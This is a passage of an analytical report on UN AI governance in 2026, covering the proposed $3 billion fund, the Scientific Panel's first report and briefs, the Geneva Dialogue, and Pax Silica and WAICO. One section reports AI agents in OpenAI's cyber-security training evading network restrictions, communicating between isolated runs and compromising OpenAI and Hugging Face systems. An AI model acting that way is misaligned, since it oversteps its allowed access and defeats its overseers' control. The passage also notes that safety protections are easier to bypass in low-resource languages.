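Five months later, at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026). The money would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* quotes him as saying this was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company".

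The fund would be small relative to the largest companies, but it would be nearly as large as the UN's whole regular budget for 2026 and more than 2,000 times what the UN set aside for the Internet Governance Forum's department. Split evenly among 130 developing countries, $3 billion would give each about $23 million. That could pay for a good deal of training and a modest amount of computing, but it would fall far short of the cost of developing a frontier model.

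The arguments about the Panel's finances mostly don't apply to the fund for AI capacity, because a few friendly governments can pay for 40 scientists' travel but are unlikely to find $3 billion. The United States will probably not help. Germany, Japan and Spain could start a smaller fund, but all three have other demands on their aid budgets. Guterres directed his comparison at the technology companies, which have the money. They also sell AI, so a fund that relied on them would probably have to decide whether poor countries could spend their grants on the donors' products.

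Developing countries kept pressing for funding. In June Uruguay, on behalf of the Group of 77, asked the Panel's co-chairs how innovative financing could work in a "predictable and accessible manner". The Panel was the wrong body to ask, since it may not recommend policies. At the Geneva Dialogue in July, the South Centre, a policy organization that developing countries set up, asked governments to establish the fund, among other specific actions (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

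### What countries have received so far

Governments have committed more readily to a network than to a fund. In Shanghai in July 2026, Guterres said more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity-building, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). Brazil had already backed the network in the General Assembly. The network could spread expertise at low cost, especially among developing countries that have faced similar problems. But contributors can choose what to offer, and that may be courses, experts or the use of an existing center rather than cash.

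The UN also launched an AI Resource Hub at the Geneva Dialogue. Marianna Richardson, who attended for an interfaith group, describes it in a blog post, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026), as a single entry point to tools that UN agencies already have. The agencies' mapping counted 508 tools in use, many of them hard to find and some of them duplicates. The hub does not pay for courses, data sets or computing time, but an official in a small ministry may save weeks by searching one site instead of dozens. It can also help agencies see where they are repeating one another's work, which matters more when budgets fall.

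The AI fellowship that WSIS+20 requested brings no new money either. When ODET announced its new partnership with the African Telecommunications Union in July, it set out shared aims but did not name a sum of money.

Some useful capacity is cheaper than the debate about a $3 billion fund suggests. In its first brief on the subject, published in November, the Panel stressed the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find where they fail or become unsafe. A university department can run such tests without training its own model. Computing power is much more expensive. At an AI safety summit in Barbados the day after the brief came out, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, for neighboring countries to share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral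 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The summit ended with a call for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more. The fund was still only a proposal from Guterres, according to the UN's own report of the meeting, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Nine months after he set the $3 billion target, no government or company appears to have pledged money toward it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to keep seeking the money.

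## The Panel's first report

The Panel did not need American support or its own budget to publish its findings. Its members took office on 12 February 2026 and first met on 3 March, when they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs, according to the United Nations. They released a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report has just under 40 pages of text and 386 references.

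### How the members wrote it

The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has seven subject chapters, including ones on the economy, security and human rights. The Panel also had seven working groups, so each group probably drafted one chapter. The Panel's members reviewed academic papers, company documents and public data sets. The Panel says in the report that it had full discretion over what to include.

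The Panel's terms allow it to consult outside experts informally, according to the United Nations' FAQ. But the Panel describes no outside review of the draft and presents wider consultation as a later step. The Panel hardly had time for a review, and the text shows some signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60 percent, the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. These discrepancies do not affect any conclusion, but an outside reader would probably have caught them.

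Under the Panel's published rule on disagreement, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. They do not explain how many members had to support a finding or what they did when they could not agree.

During the 2025 negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. The footnotes could have shown readers where opinions differed but, depending on who sat on the council, could also have given governments a way to contest the science.

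### What the Panel found

The Panel's main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It calls the result an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. For example, several of the Panel's own figures were out of date within months.

| Subject | Figure in the July report | Caveat or later evidence |
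|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | United States 75%, China 15%, everyone else 10% | Data for 2025, known clusters only |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | United States 59, China 35, everyone else 13 | Companies produced 91% of them |
| Length of software tasks that AI agents can complete | Doubles every four to seven months | By December, often a day or more of skilled work |
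| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 19% in January 2025, 88% in 2026 | AI has since proved famous open conjectures |
| Jobs of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI | Relative decline of about 15% | 19% below their peers in an August 2026 estimate |
| AI systems violating safety instructions | Main example from laboratories | A breach of two companies' systems in mid-2026 |

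The shares of computing power matter most for the brokers. The 10 percent outside the United States and China includes the whole European Union, Britain, Japan and every developing country. The shares are approximate because the data omit clusters that companies or governments keep secret, but no plausible correction would put the brokers' countries near the top.

The figure on task length comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems and measures a task by how long a human expert needs to finish it. The Panel's chart shows the length of tasks that agents can manage doubling every 6.6 months over the longer period and every 4.6 months since October 2024. The first rate is about a three-and-a-half-fold increase each year, and the second about sixfold. In July the Panel expected agents "soon" to handle work that takes programmers days or weeks. The leading models had reached the lower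 end of that range by December.

On employment, the Panel compared the American decline with Danish data that show almost no effect. The American figure comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, in which the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a gap of 19 percent in August 2026. Forecasts for the whole economy differ far more. In cautious ones, AI adds less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The Panel says research can't yet show which is closer to the truth. It is also unsure how much AI helps someone trying to cause a pandemic, and it doesn't cover the military side of that question.

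### Advice without recommendations

The report contains no formal recommendations because Resolution 79/325 requires it to be "non-prescriptive". This restriction allows governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same evidence. It also weakens the American complaint that the UN wants to dictate AI governance.

Still, the Panel came close to giving advice in places. It wrote that companies need "legal incentives" to build safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the design of persuasive systems, not only the content they produce. It suggested that the global fund proposed by Guterres "may help", and called a UN platform for talks between developers and governments "one promising option".

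The report also assumed that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for cross-border risks on this scale. Most UN members would agree, but this is a political judgment, and Washington rejects it. The Panel could drop the sentence from its next report without weakening any of its findings.

### Evidence that companies hold

The Panel may only synthesize existing research. The technology trade association CCIA had asked for this limit in February 2025, arguing correctly that synthesis would be cheap and efficient. But the limit leaves the Panel dependent on what others choose to publish, and companies hold much of the most relevant evidence about frontier AI.

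The Panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Some methods also require access to a model's internal workings. For instance, researchers can train a tool to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest, but outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless the developer gives them access. A review of published work therefore misses unreleased models, unpublished tests and undisclosed incidents.

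One such incident was under way while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was finishing its report. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cyber security training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from the Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September.

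The Panel based the brief on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It turned this evidence into a public assessment fairly quickly, which shows that outsiders can sometimes obtain evidence from companies. But this incident had a victim outside OpenAI, which gave a second company a reason to report it. The Panel may never hear of a failure that stays inside one developer.

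American backing would help here more than anywhere else in the Panel's work, because Washington could require most of the leading developers to report incidents and share the results. The European Union is a partial substitute, because providers of high-risk AI systems on its market will have to report serious incidents. But those reports will go to regulators, and Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel no right to see them.

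### The argument over independence

At the launch, Guterres called the Panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). A week later, Tucker and colleagues replied that the Panel had not shown this. Apart from their worries about donors, they objected mainly to the Panel's methods and its relations with governments, and did not doubt the members' integrity.

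The critics found it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's conclusions. This is the easiest of their points to answer, since Resolution 79/325 gives governments no right to do so. The Panel does not appear to have replied to the criticism.

Tucker and colleagues also argued that the Panel had smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to document. That is only partly fair, because the economics chapter presents conflicting studies and forecasts side by side. The complaint applies better to catastrophic risk. In July the Panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without mentioning the experts who doubt this. Its September brief did note that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely. The Panel has not yet adopted Tucker and colleagues' suggestion that it state how confident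 it is in each finding.

Another objection is that the Panel warned about companies testing their own products but relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The best example is the passage on cyber security, much of which describes what Anthropic's Mythos model found in old software and cites Anthropic's own publications. The criticism is weaker for the evidence on the length of tasks AI models can complete, which METR measures from outside the companies.

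The critics also asked why the Panel gave so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophe, and suggested that the emphasis reflected the interests of some prominent members. They probably exaggerate the imbalance, since the report has long passages on children, languages, schools and farming, but the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics. The report also cites *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) at least seven times. More than 100 experts contributed to that work, and it is a reasonable source for a literature review. But Bengio chaired it and also co-chairs the Panel, so readers need to know how the Panel checked it against other evidence.

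The overlap also raises the question of whether the UN needed a new panel. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, calls it redundant because UNESCO and ITU already cover the same ground. The safety report overlaps with the Panel's work more than either agency's does. The Panel's case for itself is that it has a standing UN mandate and covers benefits as well as risks. It can also brief every government in the Assembly, including those that took no part in the safety report.

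The dispute sharpened after the September brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated OpenAI's poor security and oversight as a puzzle about the AI model. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and holding the company legally liable would be a better remedy than more research on controlling agents. They also object to the Panel describing AI output in human terms, as when it stated that agents "willingly" accepted a sacrifice for the group. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint about the July report, though he found it "sensible" that the report attributed most harm to design and deployment decisions.

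The Panel also addressed the company's part. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it called neglected cyber security the immediate lesson but described agents adopting their own goals as the "more insidious and grave concern". It also discussed liability, but noted that causation and reasonable care are hard to establish for advanced AI.

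The two explanations are compatible. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for the breach, and engineers would still need to know why its training produced agents that evaded controls. The critics have a stronger case about language. In July the Panel itself had warned that a model's written reasoning is useful only if it faithfully reflects how the model works. That is a reason to be careful about reading motives into it.

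### Credibility with scientists and governments

More disclosure would answer many of these critics, but it might not make governments use the Panel's work. In his June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke argues that a scientific body needs political legitimacy as well as credibility, which comes from rigor and freedom from political pressure. Governments grant legitimacy to institutions that seem to respond to their priorities and represent their circumstances. They may ignore a body's findings if they have no influence over it, but too much influence damages the science.

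At the IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity, IPBES, governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, while experts judge the evidence. This takes about six or seven years for a full IPCC cycle and three for IPBES. The AI Panel has to report every year, and governments have much less say over its work.

The AI Panel also started without rules of procedure. In the older bodies, a plenary of member states adopts the rules, but governments could not agree on detailed ones for the Panel. Its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply them. Dropping the proposed plenary in June 2025 protected the scientists from political supervision, but it also removed the body that might have settled these questions.

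The Panel can still respond to governments through its choice of subjects. Its second thematic brief, in November, was on capacity-building, the first priority of the Group of 77. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and pointed to documented gains from specialized systems in health and agriculture. It also warned that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

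The briefs let the Panel react within weeks of an event, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The Panel published the September brief as an "advance unedited version", in time for the week when world leaders gather in New York. By early December, the Panel had apparently not published rules of procedure or a threshold for consensus. Oweke expects the decisions the Panel makes before its first full report, due in 2027, to determine whether governments treat the Panel as an authority.

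## The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026 and the task left for 2027

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa presented the Panel's report on 6 July, the first day of the Dialogue. Delegations had two days to discuss it, along with almost every other question about civilian AI. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, only had to sum up the discussion in their own names. Their successors have the harder job of trying to get governments to agree on something.

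### Six months of consultations

López and Tammsaar began structured consultations in January 2026, according to IT-Online, and collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

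That split could affect the result in 2027, because governments will negotiate the common understandings. If they keep to their ranking, the understandings will probably focus more on training and computing power than on the safety of frontier systems.

The resolution listed seven topics for the Dialogue, which the co-chairs grouped into four clusters: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Open-source software and open models went into the cluster on divides. The program on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page tied the clusters to lettered items in the resolution, which made it hard for any government to complain that the co-chairs had exceeded their mandate. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, which the Center on International Cooperation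 published in 2026, Joris de Mooij credits the co-chairs with designing the clusters carefully to keep every member state on board.

ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat, with support from ODET. Two diplomatic missions did most of the political work. López called them "quite small" in her closing remarks, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Tammsaar thanked three colleagues by name for 249 days "and quite many nights" of work.

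### Who came to Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page for the second Dialogue. The co-chairs' summary also lists more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations from outside national governments, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

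*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. These figures most likely count registrations. Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 "registered participants" and nearly 170 member states when he closed the meeting. The co-chairs had two more months to check before they published the lower numbers.

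At least 30 of the UN's 193 member states were absent from the Dialogue, although Guterres said in his opening speech that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, and Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table. Turnout was still good for a new meeting, with about 40 more countries than took part in the February vote on the Panel's members. Tammsaar recalled Guterres telling him that, not long before, more than 100 countries had had no involvement in international work on AI.

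The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as an effort to shift influence away from the "usual clique of Western nations". El Salvador fits that interpretation better than Estonia, which belongs to the EU and NATO.

### How the two days ran

Up to two thematic discussions ran at the same time, each with one co-chair from a government and one from outside government. Gabon's digital minister co-chaired the first with a co-founder of Yellow.ai, an AI company, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. The co-founder asked speakers to say specifically what had worked in their countries and under what conditions.

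In the plenary, ministers mostly read short national statements, and several seem to have run out of time mid-sentence. On the second afternoon, the co-chairs had to close the speakers' list before everyone had spoken, and they apologized to those left out.

Some speakers did bring proposals. Chile suggested an international network of sandboxes with common rules, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work toward a study on a global AI treaty. Zimbabwe wanted governments to recognize one another's ethics standards. The Dutch minister asked for national frameworks that work together, but not "one rulebook for the world". Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". India called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", but it had no power to make decisions.

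UN agencies also presented the mapping of AI training that WSIS+20 had requested. They found 623 initiatives across the UN system, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body. The AI Resource Hub now lists the courses and fellowships open to governments.

### The child safety pledge

In his opening speech, Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system a child can reach (the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). Companies would test these systems for risks to children, under independent oversight. They would also prevent the systems from generating sexual images of children, and would detect, report and remove such images. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to a person.

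The pledge was only a proposal, and the Dialogue did not adopt it. At a press briefing that day, an AFP reporter asked whether the pledge was ready for endorsement and whether the meeting would end with a joint statement. In reply, López named two results: the co-chairs' summary and an AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform for existing projects (the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Tammsaar welcomed the initiative on children and hoped it would bring tangible results. He also pointed to coalitions of willing governments, which can act on the subject without waiting for other members.

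### What the American adviser said

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation at the working level. The head of her office, Michael Kratsios, had already criticized the Dialogue in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), naming it as an example of forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". However, a speaker's rank is an imperfect guide to a government's interest. For example, China's speaker in the session on AI divides was its ambassador in Geneva, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

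Strickland spoke on the second afternoon. She said people would benefit from AI only if they adopted it widely, and that governments could help by using it themselves and by building trust, including through accountability for misuse. The administration was working with Congress on a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and support workers. She also promoted exports of the "full AI stack", from chips to applications, and hoped they would provide an opportunity for "bilateral diplomacy".

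Strickland's most substantial argument was about security. She said companies know the state and direction of AI development intimately and governments do not, so voluntary cooperation between them is "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up without stifling innovation. Six days earlier, the Panel had described nearly the same gap in knowledge as a problem, but Strickland gave it as a reason to rely on the companies.

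Her position has some support in American practice. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the US government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Washington can therefore learn a lot without the UN, as long as the companies cooperate. But the framework gives other governments no access, and most of them have no leading developer to ask.

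In the transcript, which breaks off during her last sentence, Strickland does not mention the UN, the Panel or the common understandings, and does not repeat her government's rejection of global governance. These omissions do not show that US policy had changed, since Trump attacked the "globalist scheme" eleven weeks later.

No other government answered her. The chair thanked her and called on Singapore's minister, who described her own country's experience with AI.

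### What the co-chairs found, and what nobody has agreed to

López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September. It is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", and UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives their wording. The statements from Geneva show how much disagreement each area can contain.

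| Area of convergence, according to the co-chairs | Contrasting positions in Geneva |
|---|---|
| AI has promise for development if governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access | The United States stressed adoption, and the EU defended legal limits on high-risk uses |
| Wide gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation | Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported a global fund, and the United States offered American technology to partner countries |
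| Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life | The EU stressed human rights law, and the Group of 77's joint statement did not mention human rights |
| Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation | Bahrain is exploring a treaty, and the United States prefers bilateral ties and voluntary work with industry |

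The co-chairs wrote the summary on their own authority and no government has agreed to it, so any delegation can later say that it never accepted the contents. Writing it this way also let the co-chairs list human rights as an area of convergence, which they might not have managed in a negotiated text.

The third area is the most doubtful. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the Group of 77's statement, and none to human rights in those of Japan and Türkiye. It concludes that governments are divided over the need for a rights-based approach. Developing countries seem less divided than this suggests. India, Indonesia and Mozambique, all members of the Group of 77, supported human rights in their own statements. So did Uruguay, which had spoken for the group in June.

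A joint statement has to be acceptable to more than 130 governments, so the omission may reflect the objections of a few. But the group usually negotiates as one at the UN. If it does so again in 2027, its position will matter more than what Uruguay or India says alone.

The co-chairs admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those differences cover most of what governments would need to settle: which uses of AI to govern together, which to take up first, and through which institutions. The four areas are mostly reasons to cooperate, which were already fairly easy to accept before the Dialogue.

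According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the summary against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and other uses. None of the four areas contains a ban. López and Tammsaar could hardly have presented one as a point of convergence when governments were so far apart on the basics.

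### New co-chairs and a shorter calendar

The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) describes the Dialogue as an initiative to promote international cooperation on AI.

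The appointment again pairs a member of the Group of 77 with a country outside it, though this time not a European one. Saint Kitts and Nevis has fewer than 60,000 people and is by far the smallest state to broker any of this work. South Korea, by contrast, has a large chip industry, its own AI developers and a military alliance with the United States. Cha may find it easier than his predecessors did to test wording on American diplomats. But the alliance does not guarantee American support, since Washington voted against South Korea's resolution on military AI in 2025.

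Williams and Cha, the new co-chairs, have 199 days between their appointment and the opening of their meeting, about seven weeks less than the 248 days of work Tammsaar counted before his. They can reuse the format, but they must also run a negotiation.

Williams and Cha's deadline is probably later than the May meeting. The common understandings are meant for the review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation dates to September 2027. Tanner and colleagues say the review coincides with the May meeting, but the two are about four months apart, and Williams and Cha could use that time to finish a text that governments had discussed in New York.

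### How one state could block the common understandings

The co-chairs, Williams and Cha, will probably look for consensus and may put a draft under a silence procedure, which means it is adopted unless a government objects. Paragraph 8 contains no fallback if one does. They could then revise the draft, report that the consultations had ended without agreement, or publish their own list, which would have no more authority than the Geneva summary.

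Supporters would still have one way around the objection, which is to turn the draft into an Assembly resolution and pass it by a majority, as they did with the Panel's members. The United States could not stop that, but it could truthfully say that the understandings were not common to all members. Other delegations could also propose amendments or rival texts, and the Russian draft of November 2026 shows that a rival text can win.

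Blocking also hurts the country that objects, because everyone can see who did it. At WSIS+20, the United States let the outcome pass even though it disliked much more of the text.

### How several states could dilute them

Dilution is more likely, because it is easier and no government has to refuse publicly. The resolution calls only for "priority areas", and governments can agree that a subject is a priority without agreeing on what to do about it.

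Suppose the first draft lists newly funded capacity-building, child protection, common safety tests, human rights and a stronger role for the UN. The United States might strike out the safety tests and the UN's role. Some members of the Group of 77 might object to human rights, and rich countries might object to the new funding. Each government would remove only what it disliked most, but the final list would be reduced to child protection and unfunded capacity-building, which every government could support without changing its policies.

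Access to AI is another candidate. EJIL: Talk! argues that universal access, together with the ability to govern the technology, is the one recurring theme that fits the UN's development work and could lead to commitments. But governments in Geneva meant different things by access. Strickland meant that partner countries would use American technology. Russia's deputy minister complained that the leading suppliers sometimes restrict access, and offered to share his country's experience with its own models. The minister from the Maldives wanted "local capability rather than permanent dependency". To reach an understanding on access, governments would have to choose between these aims or use wording vague enough to allow all of them.

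Child protection looks more promising. In June the leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, backed age-appropriate systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Tanner and colleagues. Strickland put children first when she listed the aims of the American framework. The State Department official whom Nextgov quoted that month was open to coordinating on "real-world harms". The United States could accept an understanding on children without giving up its objection to global governance. Tammsaar also thought governments might put aside their political differences on this subject.

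### How a state could ignore them

A government can also let a text pass and then disregard it, since the understandings will not be legally binding. The United States could even stay away from the consultations. Its absence might make agreement easier, and on some subjects the others could manage without it. Kenya, Brazil and Germany do not need American permission to train officials or share data. But an understanding on the safety of frontier systems that the United States ignored would have little effect on most of the companies that build them, unless other governments wrote it into the rules for their own markets.

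### A yearly meeting

Resolution 79/325 makes the Dialogue annual and names the venues for the first two years, without setting an end date. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes Geneva as where the Dialogue will "initially" meet, and the UN's page for the 2027 meeting says the Dialogue brings governments together each year. Some accounts mistakenly suggest that only one meeting is left. For example, when Tanner and colleagues' group of officials and experts discussed the summer's summits on 23 July, participants contrasted the Panel's three-year term with a Dialogue "currently mandated to convene only once more".

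The misreading is understandable, because the resolution names no venue after New York and the Assembly may reconsider the arrangements during the Compact's review. If the Assembly keeps them, there should be a third meeting in 2028, but somebody will have to appoint co-chairs, find another UN event to attach it to and persuade the agencies to lend their staff again.

### Is discussion enough?

One view is that the Dialogue's proper job is open discussion. Tammsaar told the opening session that the aim was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a space where governments can compare and contest their approaches and, where appropriate, make them work together. The United States made a related argument in August 2025, when it said that agreed understandings would hinder frank exchanges. Governments do speak more cautiously when they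 expect somebody to turn their words into a text. Taking part was also new for many poorer countries, and more than one participant in the July discussion called Geneva the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance.

The opposite view is that talk on this scale is too weak to matter. Others in the same discussion found the Dialogue abstract and doubted that it had a clear way forward, given the change of leadership at the UN and the rivalry between major powers. De Mooij thinks including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. Meanwhile, AI companies release new models several times between Dialogues.

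The Geneva plenary consisted mostly of scripted statements, although both sides assume that the meeting was a discussion. Six months earlier, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the meeting must be more than a series of such statements. López said that governments and other participants had told the co-chairs the same thing. In the plenary, the American adviser explained why governments should rely on voluntary cooperation with companies, and the European Commission's representative explained why the EU had chosen binding rules, but neither had to respond to the other.

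The case for open discussion is therefore still largely untested. Williams and Cha could test it without a new mandate. The UN already posts written statements on the Dialogue's website, so delegations could submit theirs in advance and spend more of the two days questioning one another.

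## Brokers that joined US-led or Chinese-led groups

El Salvador joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, less than two weeks before its co-chair, Egriselda López, opened the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026. It joined at a summit in Washington, as did Costa Rica, one of the two brokers of Resolution 79/325. Estonia, the Dialogue's other co-chair, became an observer of the group. Ten days after the Dialogue opened, Kenya signed the founding agreement of an AI organization based in Shanghai. A broker depends on other governments' trust, so these ties could affect how those governments receive its drafts.

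### What Pax Silica asks and offers

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The seven founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). By August 2026, the group had 25 signatories.

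Members sign the short *Pax Silica Declaration*, which MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital ministry, describes as non-binding. They say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against dumping and other "non-market practices", and build trusted networks and data centers. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own rules that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Washington could, for instance, ask a member to stop restricted chips from passing through its ports, and the member could refuse without breaking any legal obligation. The declaration does not name China, but it is usually interpreted as anti-China, as in the title of Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*.

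In return, members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration promises no specific chips, models or sums of money. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who did much to design Pax Silica, said at the June summit that Washington had taken a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing its most advanced models, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). A small member therefore cannot count on getting those models early.

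The most concrete project so far is a system for checking the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speeding up their shipment. Tanner and colleagues report that on 1 July the State Department advertised roughly three funding agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The project will begin as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and other members may join later if it works. Most of the benefits for Costa Rica and El Salvador are still prospective. Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but lists the common criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States.

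### The statement on AI opportunity

The June summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the United States and 34 others signed. It says more than the declaration about how governments should treat AI. The signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. They plan joint research on energy and chips, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries.

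The Pax Silica Summit joint statement is closer to American policy than anything the brokers negotiated at the UN, but it uses soft verbs ("aim", "seek", "endeavor") and does not mention the UN or reject international rules. Bahrain signed it without belonging to Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Less than two weeks later, Bahrain still brought its exploratory work on a global AI treaty to Geneva.

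### The organization in Shanghai

China's project is more formal. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO's purpose is to promote "international cooperation and global governance on artificial intelligence" and keep the technology beneficial, safe and fair, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). President Xi presented it as a response to the call of the Global South.

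The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, none of them in the European Union or the G7. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, notes that most members have limited technology of their own and asks whether they will shape the organization or end up adopting standards led by China.

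Under its founding agreement, WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is independent of the UN, so the General Assembly cannot give it instructions. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave the project some prestige, even though the UN has its own AI forum. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and the UN is still the only one of these institutions that offers a seat to all 193 UN member states.

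Governments have been slower to ratify the agreement than to sign it. In November, China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reports that China was first. Kenya had therefore signed but not ratified the agreement at that point, and WAICO was not yet fully operating. If Kenya ratifies, it will join an international organization by treaty, a greater commitment than Costa Rica or El Salvador made by signing the Pax Silica declaration.

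### Where the six brokers stand

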